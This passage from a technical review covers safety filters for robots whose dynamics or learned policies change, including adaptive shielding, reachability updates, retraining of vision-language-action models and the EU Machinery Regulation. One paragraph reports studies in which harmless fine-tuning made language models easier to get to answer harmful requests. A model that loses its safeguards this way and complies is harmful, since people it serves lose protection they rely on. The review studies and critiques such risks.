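The proof depends on θ staying constant. If the slope suddenly steepens, the error in the estimate jumps, and the reserve may no longer cover it. A second theorem allows the range of possible values to shrink during use but not grow, and the true value must stay inside it. An engineer could allow for slow changes by widening the range as measurements age. For example, if friction falls by at most 0.02 per second, a lower limit of 0.5 should return to 0.2 after 15 seconds without new data. That design would need its own proof and would not help on a wet patch, where friction drops instantly.

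The braking robot also doesn't quite fit the equations of Lopez and colleagues, because friction changes the effect of the brake command itself. Their equations treat the effect of each command as known and add the unknown part to it. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, allow for both kinds of unknown and narrow the range of possible values during use, but they tested this only on two numerical examples. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) covers unknown constants and bounded outside disturbances together.

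### Safe Deep Policy Adaptation

It is hard to write down equations with a few unknown constants for a car that is dragging a chair. Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, therefore trained neural networks to infer the dynamics from recent motion. Their method, SafeDPA, has four phases:

1. In simulation, a network learns to predict the robot's next state under varying conditions, such as different drag forces. It receives a compressed description of the conditions, z. A policy then learns the task with z as one of its inputs.
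2. A real robot can't read off these conditions, so another network learns to infer z from the last few states and actions.
3. The researchers adjust the two prediction networks with a small amount of data from the real robot.
4. In use, the robot infers z at every step, the policy proposes an action, and a safety filter checks it.

The filter allows an action only if the predicted margin at the next step satisfies

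h_next ≥ (1 − η)h + ε

where η limits how much of the margin the robot may use up in one step, and ε allows for prediction errors. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 m, a margin of 1.0 m may fall to a predicted 0.95 m.

The theorem guarantees safety if an action that satisfies this condition always exists and ε is large enough. If the barrier's own scale factor is 1, "large enough" means

ε > e_f + A e_g + e_z(S_f + A S_g)

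where e_f is the largest error in predicting how the robot would move without a command, e_g is the largest error in predicting the effect of a command, and A is the size of the largest command. The largest error in z is e_z, while S_f and S_g measure how sensitive the two predictions are to z. Suppose that e_f and e_g are 0.01, A is 1, e_z is 0.02, and both sensitivities are 2. Then ε must exceed 0.10. If the robot picks up an unfamiliar load and e_z rises to 0.2, ε must exceed 0.82.

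Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact limits on these errors is difficult, and suggest estimating ε statistically from the real data collected in the third phase. But they collected those data while the robot, a small car, drove in circles on an empty floor with nothing attached. An ε estimated from them could easily be too small for a car with a chair in tow. (The sign of ε also differs between the paper's filter and its theorem. The proof needs the sign used in the filter, which makes the condition stricter.)

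The car was a one-tenth-scale racing model that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The researchers trained its networks on 20 million simulated steps and 20,000 real ones, or about 17 minutes of driving if they recorded at the controller's 20 steps per second. The car inferred z and filtered its actions within the 0.05 seconds available for each step. In some runs it towed a cardboard box or a chair, neither of which was in the simulated or real training data. The baselines were SafeDPA without the real data and Rapid Motor Adaptation, which also infers conditions from recent motion but has no safety filter. The researchers trained Rapid Motor Adaptation with a penalty for collisions.

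| Safety rate | Nothing attached | Box | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| SafeDPA without real data | 34% | 70% | 45% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with penalty | 25% | 50% | 25% |

On average, SafeDPA was safe in 88% of runs, compared with 50% without the small amount of real data and 33% for Rapid Motor Adaptation. That is about 2.7 times the rate for Rapid Motor Adaptation, a large improvement but not the 300% increase that the researchers claim. Oddly, SafeDPA did worst with nothing attached, the condition in which the researchers had collected their real data. They don't report how many runs they did, so this may be due to chance. But the robot collided in a quarter of the runs with nothing attached, so the theorem's conditions did not hold there.

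### Adaptive shielding for hidden parameters

Instead of fixing ε in advance, a robot can adjust it in response to its recent prediction errors. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Their predictor, called a function encoder, consists of several neural networks trained in advance, each of which represents a basic pattern of motion. The predicted next state is a weighted sum of the patterns:

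ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

where s is the current state, a is the action, and g₁ to g_k are the patterns. During use, only the weights b₁ to b_k change. Suppose that one pattern predicts a slide of 10 cm after a certain brake command and another predicts 2 cm. If the robot keeps sliding 6 cm, weights of 0.5 each fit the data. The software finds the weights by least squares, which is quick because it doesn't retrain any network. The policy also receives the weights as a description of the current dynamics.

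The shield leaves the policy alone while the robot is far from any hazard. Closer in, it samples several actions from the policy and gives each one a score:

score = predicted clearance − 2LΓ

Here Γ is an adaptive conformal bound on the prediction error. Like the pedestrian margins, it grows after each miss. L is 1 if the clearance is an ordinary distance. An action with a predicted clearance of 0.30 m scores 0.10 when Γ is 0.10 m, so it passes. If a few misses raise Γ to 0.16 m, the same action scores −0.02 and fails. The robot chooses at random from the highest-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring one, because this shield has no verified braking motion to fall back on.

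The paper's theorem limits the average share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the chosen miss rate, 2% in the experiments, and ε̄ allows for steps at which no safe action is available. If ε̄ is 0, the limit is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. If ε̄ is 0.1, it is 11.8%. The theorem states only that some suitable ε̄ between 0 and 1 exists, which is always true, because at ε̄ = 1 the limit is 100%. It also assumes that Γ covers the error with a probability of 98% at each step, but the adaptive rule ensures this only as a long-run average.

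Kwon and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, with two kinds of robot that had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. They varied gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia, drawing each value from 0.3–1.7 in training and from 0.15–0.3 and 1.7–2.5 in testing, which also had more obstacles. They compared the new method with six established methods for safe reinforcement learning, which were given the true values that the new method had to infer.

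The best version combined the shield with a change to training that discouraged actions with a high long-term safety risk. It kept violations low and performed well across the tasks, while two baselines also had few violations but performed worse on them. The combined version took 5–45% more computing time per episode than the method it was built on, and the shield had to check actions 7–29% of the time.

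These results are good evidence that the method can cope with unfamiliar dynamics. But the hidden values changed only between episodes, so the tests did not cover changes during an episode, such as a robot driving from a dry floor onto a wet one.

### Recalculating the safe set while the robot moves

A robot can also keep an explicit model and recalculate the safe set when the model changes. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives every state a value, which is the smallest clearance the robot would have from then on if it always took the best action under the worst possible disturbance. States with a value of zero or more make up the safe set. For example, consider a robot that is 0.80 m from a wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and able to avoid it only by braking. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, the robot needs 0.41 m to stop, so the value is 0.80 − 0.41 = 0.39 m. If μ is 0.2, the value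 is −0.22 m, so the same state is unsafe.

Researchers have used this method for some years to supervise robots that learn. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* proposed checking the safety model against new observations in real time. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) proposed starting with a conservative safe set and updating it as the robot learns about its dynamics.

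In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a real TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, while it learned by trial and error. Their software starts with an approximate model, identifies where the model's errors matter for safety, and makes the filter more conservative accordingly. They report that the robot learned safely "with minimal human intervention", which suggests that someone still had to step in occasionally. Their method corrects a model that is inaccurate in places, which is a different problem from detecting a sudden change, such as the floor becoming wet.

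Calculating the values from scratch takes too long to do while driving, because the software needs a grid that covers every combination of position, direction and speed. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, therefore start from an existing approximation and keep correcting it. At each update, the new value at a grid point is

h_new = min{ℓ, h + Δt × r}

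where ℓ is the present clearance, h is the old value, Δt is a short time step, and r is how fast the value changes under the best action and the worst disturbance. They call this method RefineCBF. A more cautious version responds to a harmful change by only lowering values until they settle, and then lets them rise again where that is safe. A third method, HJ-Patch, updates only grid points near the edge of the safe set. It needs less computing power, but it can't enlarge the safe set. Tonkens and colleagues prove that with the cautious version or HJ-Patch, an update never increases the number of states wrongly marked as safe, as long as the surroundings don't change again.

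In one simulation, a Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot, discovered obstacles with a short-range laser scanner. Calculating the values from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. Using a separate barrier function for each obstacle also led to collisions, because sometimes no command could satisfy all of them. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to keep up, while HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. In the remaining run, a communication delay held up two consecutive updates to the filter, which may explain the failure.

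The researchers then tested RefineCBF and its cautious version on real robots. The baseline used the same filter but received no information about changes after the start.

| Robot | Unexpected change | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal | A block falls across its path | Reached the goal consistently in 5 trials | Collided |
| Quadcopter | A second obstacle is hidden behind the first | Safe in 10 of 10 flights | Collided in all 10 |
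| Quadcopter | A fan blows across a narrow passage | Succeeded in 9 of 10 flights | Failed in all 10 |

The filter chose a command 50 times a second, while a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor updated the values two to five times a second. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver designed to do this kind of calculation on the robot itself.

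The falling block and the hidden obstacle changed the surroundings, while only the fan changed how the robot moved. The quadcopter didn't have to estimate the wind's strength itself, because the researchers had already fitted wind limits for different fan speeds, and a simulated flow sensor triggered the switch to those limits. The baseline shows that ignoring the fan was dangerous, but not that updating the values was the best response. A more informative baseline would have assumed from the start that the fan was on.

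### Between the change and its detection

SafeDPA was tested on a real car, but the researchers attached the chair or box before the run began. The dynamics did change partway through the run in the quadcopter's ten flights past the fan. One of those flights failed, so the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't guarantee safety just after a harmful change, because the robot may already be in a state that has become unsafe. The robot also keeps moving while the filter adjusts. At the update rates they achieved, a robot travelling at 2 m/s covers 0.4–1.0 m between updates. After the quadcopter detected the hidden obstacle, the filter's values took up to 2 seconds to settle, and the wheeled robot in the friction example would travel 4 m in that time. They also intend the method mainly for surroundings that change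 occasionally and then stay the same for a while, whereas a person walking about changes them continuously.

Faster computing would not solve the problem for friction, because a robot that rolls onto a wet floor at a steady speed moves much as it did on the dry floor. It may get its first evidence of the change only when it brakes for a person. The X-15's controller detected changes in the aircraft's dynamics by continually raising its gain to the verge of oscillation. A wheeled robot could instead test its brakes briefly every 2 m, but it could still travel nearly 2 m into the wet patch before detecting the change.

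Until then, only a limit that doesn't depend on the friction estimate can protect people. Near them, the robot could always allow 1.02 m for stopping, or it could drive 37% slower, at 1.26 m/s. At that speed, it could safely keep the shorter distance of 0.41 m even on the wet floor, as long as μ is never below 0.2. It could still use the friction estimate to drive faster where nobody can reach it and a mistake would only damage a shelf.

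A change in load is easier to handle, because the robot often causes it by picking something up. Suppose the arm at the assembly station grips a part that increases its moving mass by half, while its brakes supply the same force. Its stopping time rises from 0.30 to 0.45 s and its braking distance from 0.15 to 0.225 m. The protective distance grows from 0.89 m to about 1.2 m, mostly because the worker has more time to walk towards the arm. The controller can assume the heaviest permitted part whenever the gripper closes, and shorten the distance only after weighing the part. This wouldn't protect anyone if a colleague added a box to a waiting mobile robot, so that robot would need to weigh its load again before moving off.

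## Large learned policies that are updated after installation

Most of the robots described so far change only a few numbers during use, such as a walking speed, an error margin or an estimate of friction. A company can also collect data from its robots at work, retrain the whole policy and install the new version. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, does this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Because all of a VLA's skills share one network, retraining it on one task can change how the robot performs others.

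### How π∗0.6 learns from use

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso with two robot arms. The VLA combines a four-billion-parameter model, trained on images and text, with a smaller network that generates movements. It takes in camera images, joint positions and an instruction, writes a sub-task such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces joint and gripper commands at 50 per second.

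The developers pre-train the network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of one task. Next, robots attempt the task and record what they do. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

The labels determine the reward. Each time step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large extra amount. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. The developers can then judge each stretch of an attempt by its advantage:

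A = R_before − R_after − N

where N is the number of steps in the stretch, and R_before and R_after are the predicted numbers of remaining steps at its start and end. If the prediction falls from 500 to 430 over 50 steps, A is 20, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If it falls only to 480, A is −30.

For retraining, the software adds "Advantage: positive" to the network's input if A exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. It always labels an operator's corrections positive, which assumes that the corrections are good. The network learns to imitate both good and bad actions, each with its label. When the robot is back in use, the input always contains the positive label, so the network produces the actions it has learned to associate with fast progress.

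The policy stays fixed while the robot is working. The developers collect a batch of data, retrain the policy and install the result, so they can test each version before anyone uses it. They start each retraining from the pre-trained network instead of the latest version because they found that this helps avoid drift over several updates.

Using data from the robots' own attempts, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and on a laundry task with many kinds of clothing. With T-shirts and shorts, output rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its output fell after the first round and reached twice the starting level only after the second, so even an update that uses new data from the right task can temporarily make a robot worse.

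Amin and colleagues measured success rate and successes per hour, but neither measures how safe the robot was before or after an update. Some accidents count as failures, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the metal filter holder, but an arm that passed a few centimetres from someone's face would still count as a success if it then served the coffee on time.

The reward also favours speed. A robot that waits for a person to move a hand out of the way loses a point at every step, and gains nothing unless carrying on would have made the attempt fail. Developers could correct this by labelling an attempt as a failure whenever the arm comes too close to someone. The retrained policy should then bring the arm too close less often, though the method does not guarantee this.

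Engineers can also change the robot's behaviour without retraining by adjusting a factor β, which determines how strongly the positive label influences the chosen action. Amin and colleagues normally set β to 1, and warn that high values can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive actions. A safety test at β = 1 is therefore not enough for a robot that will run at a higher value.

### Evidence that updates make policies less safe

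Fine-tuning can damage a policy even when training accuracy is high. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 report on experiments with a real UR5 arm, describes this happening to OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but when the researchers repeated their earlier checks with identical inputs, the model's outputs differed markedly from the original's, and it responded only weakly to the images. A validation loop might have revealed the problem sooner, but they had trained the model without one.

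An average success rate can also hide the damage. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time on nine tasks and 90% on a tenth. If an update raises the nine to 90% and reduces the tenth to zero, the average is still 81%. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this kind of collapse in a small VLA that kept learning by trial and error in simulation. With a fixed amount of random exploration, the policy lost whole tasks in two of three training runs. Adjusting the exploration to the policy's uncertainty prevented this in all three.

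Updates don't always cause forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports robust results over a sequence of ten real tasks, and *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) cites evidence that language models forget less when they learn from their own attempts than when they imitate a fixed set of examples. However, these results concern skills, and a robot can keep all its skills while becoming rougher or faster near people.

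The most direct evidence about safety comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA not to do one prohibited task, such as turning on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack. In each simulated test, the original policy began the task and the fine-tuned policy took over partway through. They counted how often the robot still completed the task and how often a physical incident occurred, such as a dropped object.

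| Policy that takes over | Completes the prohibited task | Physical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained to move away from the demonstrated actions | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| The same, while practising permitted tasks | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Trained to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Five of the six existing methods compared (the table shows three) raised the incident rate above the original 12.1%, although all six were meant to suppress unwanted behaviour. A policy that has learned only what not to do may open its gripper and drop the bottle. Some policies also looked safe when tested from the start of a task but always turned on the stove when they took over halfway. Companies rarely switch policies mid-task, but a robot could face the same situation if a person handed it a half-finished job.

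Liu and colleagues' own method teaches the robot to stay still instead of performing the prohibited task. It replaces every recorded action in the demonstrations of that task with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. The robot practises this together with its permitted tasks, because without them it forgot how to do anything else. With this combined training, its success rate on permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.9% in one test suite and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another.

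There were no incidents partly because the researchers included only tasks in which a scripted hold had already worked. A learned hold is also a weaker safeguard than the verified braking of the learning arm described earlier, because it is stored in the same network as everything else and the next update could erase it.

Fine-tuning can also improve safety. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a navigation policy through practice in simulation raised its success rate from 60.1% to 68.7% in familiar surroundings. In its examples, the original policy planned paths through glass walls and clipped cabinet legs, while the fine-tuned policy avoided both.

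Studies of language models suggest the opposite. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning two models on harmless data, such as mathematics problems and code, made it easier to get them to answer harmful requests. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that also process images. These findings are a good reason to check a VLA after an update, although refusing a harmful request is very different from keeping a robot arm away from a person.

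None of these studies compared contacts, near misses or forces around real people before and after an update, so it is still unknown whether a typical update makes a VLA more or less dangerous to the person beside it.

### Training a policy to respect safety limits

SafeVLA, an early attempt to prevent such harm, adds safety constraints to the training itself. *ShieldVLA* (2026) explains that methods of this kind mostly use soft penalties on the expected total cost. In general form, training maximises

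reward − λ(cost − d)

where cost is the average number of violations per task, d is the number that the designer will accept, and λ is a penalty that grows for as long as the cost exceeds d. If d is 0.01, a policy that hits something once in every 100 tasks meets the constraint. *VLSA* (2025) objects for this reason that such training leaves no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary when the robot is at work.

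*ShieldVLA* instead learns from images which situations are safe. Training rewards progress on the task inside this safe region and getting back to safety near its edge. Robot recordings rarely come with a safety label for every moment, so a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, scores them against written criteria. On five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. That is a large improvement, but 43% of the cost remains, and how meaningful the cost is depends on the quality of the scores.

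A real robot that learns what is dangerous by trial and error can cause harm in the process. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that unsafe exploration has physical consequences, unlike a language model's mistakes. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this risk by training the policy inside a video-prediction model, so collisions happen only in predicted images.

A single network may also struggle to learn both jobs. In tests reported in *VLA-Stem* (2026), collision rates remained substantial in several settings even after extra training on avoidance. *VLA-Stem* instead assigns avoidance to a separate, smaller policy, which follows the VLA's proposed path and departs from it when something is in the way. This arrangement completed more tasks without a collision than the alternatives. It should also make updates easier to check, since engineers can retrain the VLA without changing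 the smaller policy. They would still need to test whether the smaller policy can follow the new paths.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, state what a robot that keeps learning should achieve. After each round of learning, it should still perform almost as well on every earlier task κ as it once did, and

cost_κ ≤ d_κ

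should hold for the new task and all the earlier ones. Their simulations include an arm that has to do various tasks without tipping over a coffee mug, and running robots that lose a leg and must stay below a speed limit. Existing methods generally failed to respect the limits and remember earlier tasks at the same time. Protecting the parts of the network that had mattered most for earlier tasks helped, but only partly. The test was also easier than reality in one respect, because the software told the robots when conditions had changed.

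### Safety filters for spills

A robot that pours coffee can scald someone without touching them. Engineers can't easily define this harm by the distance between robot and person, and braking may cause it, because a sudden stop can spill a full cup. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore built a safety filter that learns from images what a spill looks like and which movements lead to one.

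The filter uses a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how those numbers will change after a given action. (In one experiment the list had 544 numbers.) People label images as showing a failure or not, and a classifier learns to give z a score ℓ(z), which is negative when something has already spilled. The software then calculates

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max E[V(z′)]}

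where z′ is the predicted next state, E is an average over possible predictions, and the maximum is over the robot's actions. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation that the wheeled robots used for obstacles, with predicted images in place of a map. Suppose that the robot has pulled an open bag of sweets upwards too fast. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.5. But if even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, V(z) is −0.3 already. A filter that takes over while V is still positive can prevent the spill.

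Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter scored 0.984 out of 1 at recognising unsafe states and reduced the safety failures of a policy trained by imitation by 63.6%. On a real robot arm, the filter let an operator lift and pull the bag freely but corrected movements that would have spilled the sweets.

Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The average in the formula also weakens this assurance. If an action leads to a value of +1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8 and the filter allows it, despite a 10% chance of an unavoidable spill. They mention that the formula could use the worst of several predictions instead.

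Engineers could update a VLA without changing such a filter, but a faster policy may produce movements that are missing from the world model's training data, and its predictions are least reliable for such movements. The risk is greater if the filter takes its input from the VLA's own network, because updating the VLA then changes that input.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to limits stated in words. One filter learns many such limits, and it reduced collisions in tests. But collision rates remained high in a grasping task and a wiping task when the filter used only images and language.

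### Who may loosen a limit

Some systems let users change the safety limit while the robot is in use. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets in one corner of a table. The filter compares the world model's representation of the current scene with its representation of the picture, and takes control when the robot is heading for a scene too similar to the one pictured.

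The software uses conformal prediction to choose the threshold at which two images count as too similar. It sets the threshold from pairs of images that people consider alike, and should then recognise at least a share 1 − α of such pairs. The tests with a real arm used α = 0.1, so up to one match in ten could be missed. The guarantee also covers only the similarity score itself. The robot applies the threshold to a learned forecast of that score, which can be wrong.

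In a simulated driving test, users could define "too close" as 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, so larger settings kept it farther away, as intended. But at the 0.5 m setting, the car entered the forbidden area in 7.6% of runs, although it could have stayed out from where each of those runs began. With the real arm, which swept sweets across a table, Agrawal and colleagues report violations below 2%.

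Replacing a picture can also remove a protection. In the paper's example, the robot must first keep objects out of one area, and later has to collect them there while avoiding another. Losing the first limit is harmless when the objects are sweets, but a user who replaced a picture of a blocked fire exit with one of a scratched table would cancel the more important limit.

Words can have the same effect. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, let a driver describe how a car should behave. A language model turns the description into a safe set and into starting assumptions about the road, and later revises both using data from earlier drives. A separate controller calculates Ψ, the probability that the car will stay in the safe set over the next stretch of road, and accepts only commands for which

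(E[Ψ_next] − Ψ)/Δt ≥ −a(Ψ − (1 − ε))

where Δt is the time between commands, a is a constant between 0 and 1, and ε is the risk that the user accepts. It has the same form as the control barrier condition, with a probability in place of a distance. If ε is 0.1, Ψ is 0.94, a is 0.5 and Δt is 0.1 s, the expected probability may fall by at most 0.002 in one step. A theorem shows that its average then never falls below 90%.

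The theorem holds for whatever safe set the language model writes. If a driver says that drifting over the line is fine, the certificate remains correct but guarantees less. A false statement about the road does more harm. Suppose the driver says the road is dry, and the software assumes a 95% chance that it is dry and a 5% chance that it is icy. If the car's probability of staying safe is 99% on a dry road and 20% on ice, Ψ is about 95%, even when the road is icy and the true probability is 20%. Measurements will eventually correct the assumption, but the car may leave the road first. Wang and colleagues tested the system only in simulated lane-keeping.

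Users differ in what they want. In a study reported in *Text2Interaction* (2024), a real robot arm handed a screwdriver to 18 people. Half of them chose an intermediate controller setting and half an expert one, which the researchers interpreted as a general preference for a faster robot. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) adjust a control barrier function until a joystick pushes back the way a user has demonstrated. They measured how closely the function matched the user's preference, which does not show whether the preference was safe.

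*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) proposes that users label examples of robot behaviour as safe, risky or unsafe and change the labels as they come to trust the robot. The paper reports no experiments. Its most important design suggestion is that a filter based on these labels could be combined with the robot's existing filters. If an action has to pass all of them, the user can make the robot more cautious than the fixed limit set by the existing filters, but never less.

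At the assembly station, that would mean a protective distance of

S = max(0.89 m, S_user)

A nervous new worker might set S_user to 1.5 m and reduce it over the following weeks. Reducing it below 0.89 m would have no effect, whatever the worker said, demonstrated or showed the robot in a picture. That limit depends on the robot's brakes and on how fast people can walk, so growing trust is no reason to change it. Only someone who has recalculated the limit should be able to change it, such as the safety engineer who had to approve the smaller protective fields in the factory cells.

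Users should not have this power for two further reasons. First, other people in the room may not have agreed to a user's personal setting, so it should also lapse when someone else arrives. Second, workers may not be able to consent freely. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* warns that employees may feel pressured to share personal data with a robot because doing so makes them more efficient. An employer who counts parts per hour could similarly pressure a worker to let the robot come closer.

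### Testing an update before release

Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing a new set of weights from activating it on a particular robot. The distinction is useful because the same weights may run on robots with different tools, computers and safety equipment. The system working beside a person always combines a policy, a monitor, a filter and a fallback, and there are good reasons to test them together each time one part changes.

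The main reason is that a filter changes the situations the policy encounters. AEGIS, the safety layer from *VLSA*, corrects a VLA's actions after the VLA has chosen them. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compared AEGIS with its own method, which makes corrections while the VLA is still generating the action. In simulated tasks with many steps, AEGIS succeeded 43.75% of the time and the paper's method 76.75%. The late corrections probably took the robot into situations unlike its training data, as barrier-based filters can do with policies learned from demonstrations. An update can therefore change how well a policy copes with such corrections, and a test of the policy alone would not reveal this.

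An update can also make the robot's fallback inappropriate. Holding still is a good fallback for a robot that carries bottles, but if an update enables it to fry food, holding still could mean leaving a pan on a hot stove.

The experiments in this section suggest that, in such a test, engineers should run the old and new versions from the same starting points, including halfway through a task and just after the filter has intervened. They should also report results for each task separately and count drops, contacts and close approaches, even in successful runs.

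Testing each update is difficult because it takes so many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a certain accident happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without that accident. If each attempt takes five minutes, testing one task after one update takes 250 hours, or more than two and a half days of continuous work for four robots. A company that retrains its policy every week could not do this for dozens of tasks with real robots.

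A verified stop makes the problem much smaller, because after an update engineers only have to check that the assumptions behind its proof still hold, for example that the robot doesn't now pick up heavier objects or take longer to react. But the proof covers only a moving arm striking someone. The company would still need the 3,000 attempts for other ways a general-purpose robot might hurt someone, such as spilling hot coffee or dropping a knife.

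## European rules for machines whose behaviour changes after sale

The main law for a company that retrains a robot already at work in a European factory is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery. It will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive of 2006. An amendment of July 2026 changed how it deals with artificial intelligence but not that date. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, make it meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, and affix the CE marking to show that it complies.

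The Regulation exempts machinery built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so few of the experimental robots described so far would have to comply. It would apply to commercial versions of the same robots in factories and warehouses. Most road vehicles are covered by other laws instead, and aircraft are excluded where aviation law already covers the risk.

### Limits on what a machine may learn

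The most important rule for adaptation, in section 1.2.1 of Annex III on control systems, applies to every machine. The manufacturer sets the limits of the machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. A safety function is a function that carries out a protective measure, such as stopping an arm when someone comes too close, and whose failure could increase a risk. Once the limits are set, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's "learning phase".

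The arm at the assembly station would break this rule by shortening its protective distance from 0.89 m to 0.57 m. The rule applies whether the 0.8 m/s behind the change came from a neural network or from a line of code that recorded the highest speed so far. A worker who told the arm to come closer would also break the rule. But the arm could lengthen its distance, or shorten a longer one down to a minimum the manufacturer had verified, because neither change creates a hazard.

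The Regulation doesn't specify how likely a hazard must be before a change "could lead" to it. A conformal margin that misses one error in ten clearly could lead to a hazard if nothing else protected the person, but this is less clear for a margin that misses one in a million. The Regulation allows for the possibility that the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from fully meeting an objective, but it sets no acceptable failure rate.

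Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy have to meet three further requirements:

1. They must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
2. They must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and someone must keep each record for a year.
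3. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

Engineers can define the movement space of a robot arm on a bench as a volume and check the joint positions against it. The task is harder to define for a robot that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. If the manufacturer defines the task as "household and catering work", the limit excludes very little.

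It is also unclear how much the robot must record. The shield for the learning arm described earlier makes 250 checks a second, or 7.2 million in an eight-hour shift. A record of every check would help an investigator most, but a manufacturer might argue that only the checks that made the arm brake were decisions. A separate rule requires every machine to keep a log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Both kinds of record are only for proving compliance to an authority that asks for them, so these rules give an injured worker no right to see them.

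The requirement that someone can correct the machine doesn't specify who, how quickly or by what means. An engineer can easily reset a number in a settings file, but retraining a large network to correct one fault might introduce another, so the manufacturer would do better to keep an earlier version that it can reinstall.

Other requirements in Annex III cover harms that the technical guarantees leave out. The verified stop doesn't prevent a part from slipping out of the gripper, but the European Union requires that no piece held by a machine fall or be ejected. Protective devices must also remain fully effective or trigger a stop, so an arm that sped up because boxes had blocked its camera would be unlawful. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

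### Who checks a learned safety function

Manufacturers carry out the conformity assessment for most machines themselves. For certain riskier categories, the Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. These categories include some safety equipment but not ordinary robots.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Robot with a conventional safety controller built in | The manufacturer |
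| Conventional person detector or safety logic unit, sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety component, sold separately, with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function | A notified body |
| Machine with such a system built in | A notified body, for that system only |

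The last two rows come from points 5 and 6 of Annex I, Part A. A manufacturer doesn't need another outside assessment just because it builds a learned safety component into a robot, if a notified body has already assessed that component.

The manufacturer can ask the notified body to examine a sample of the product, verify each unit, or assess the company's quality assurance. The last option probably suits a learning product best, because a sample's behaviour may change after the examination, while the company can keep using the same procedures for training and testing.

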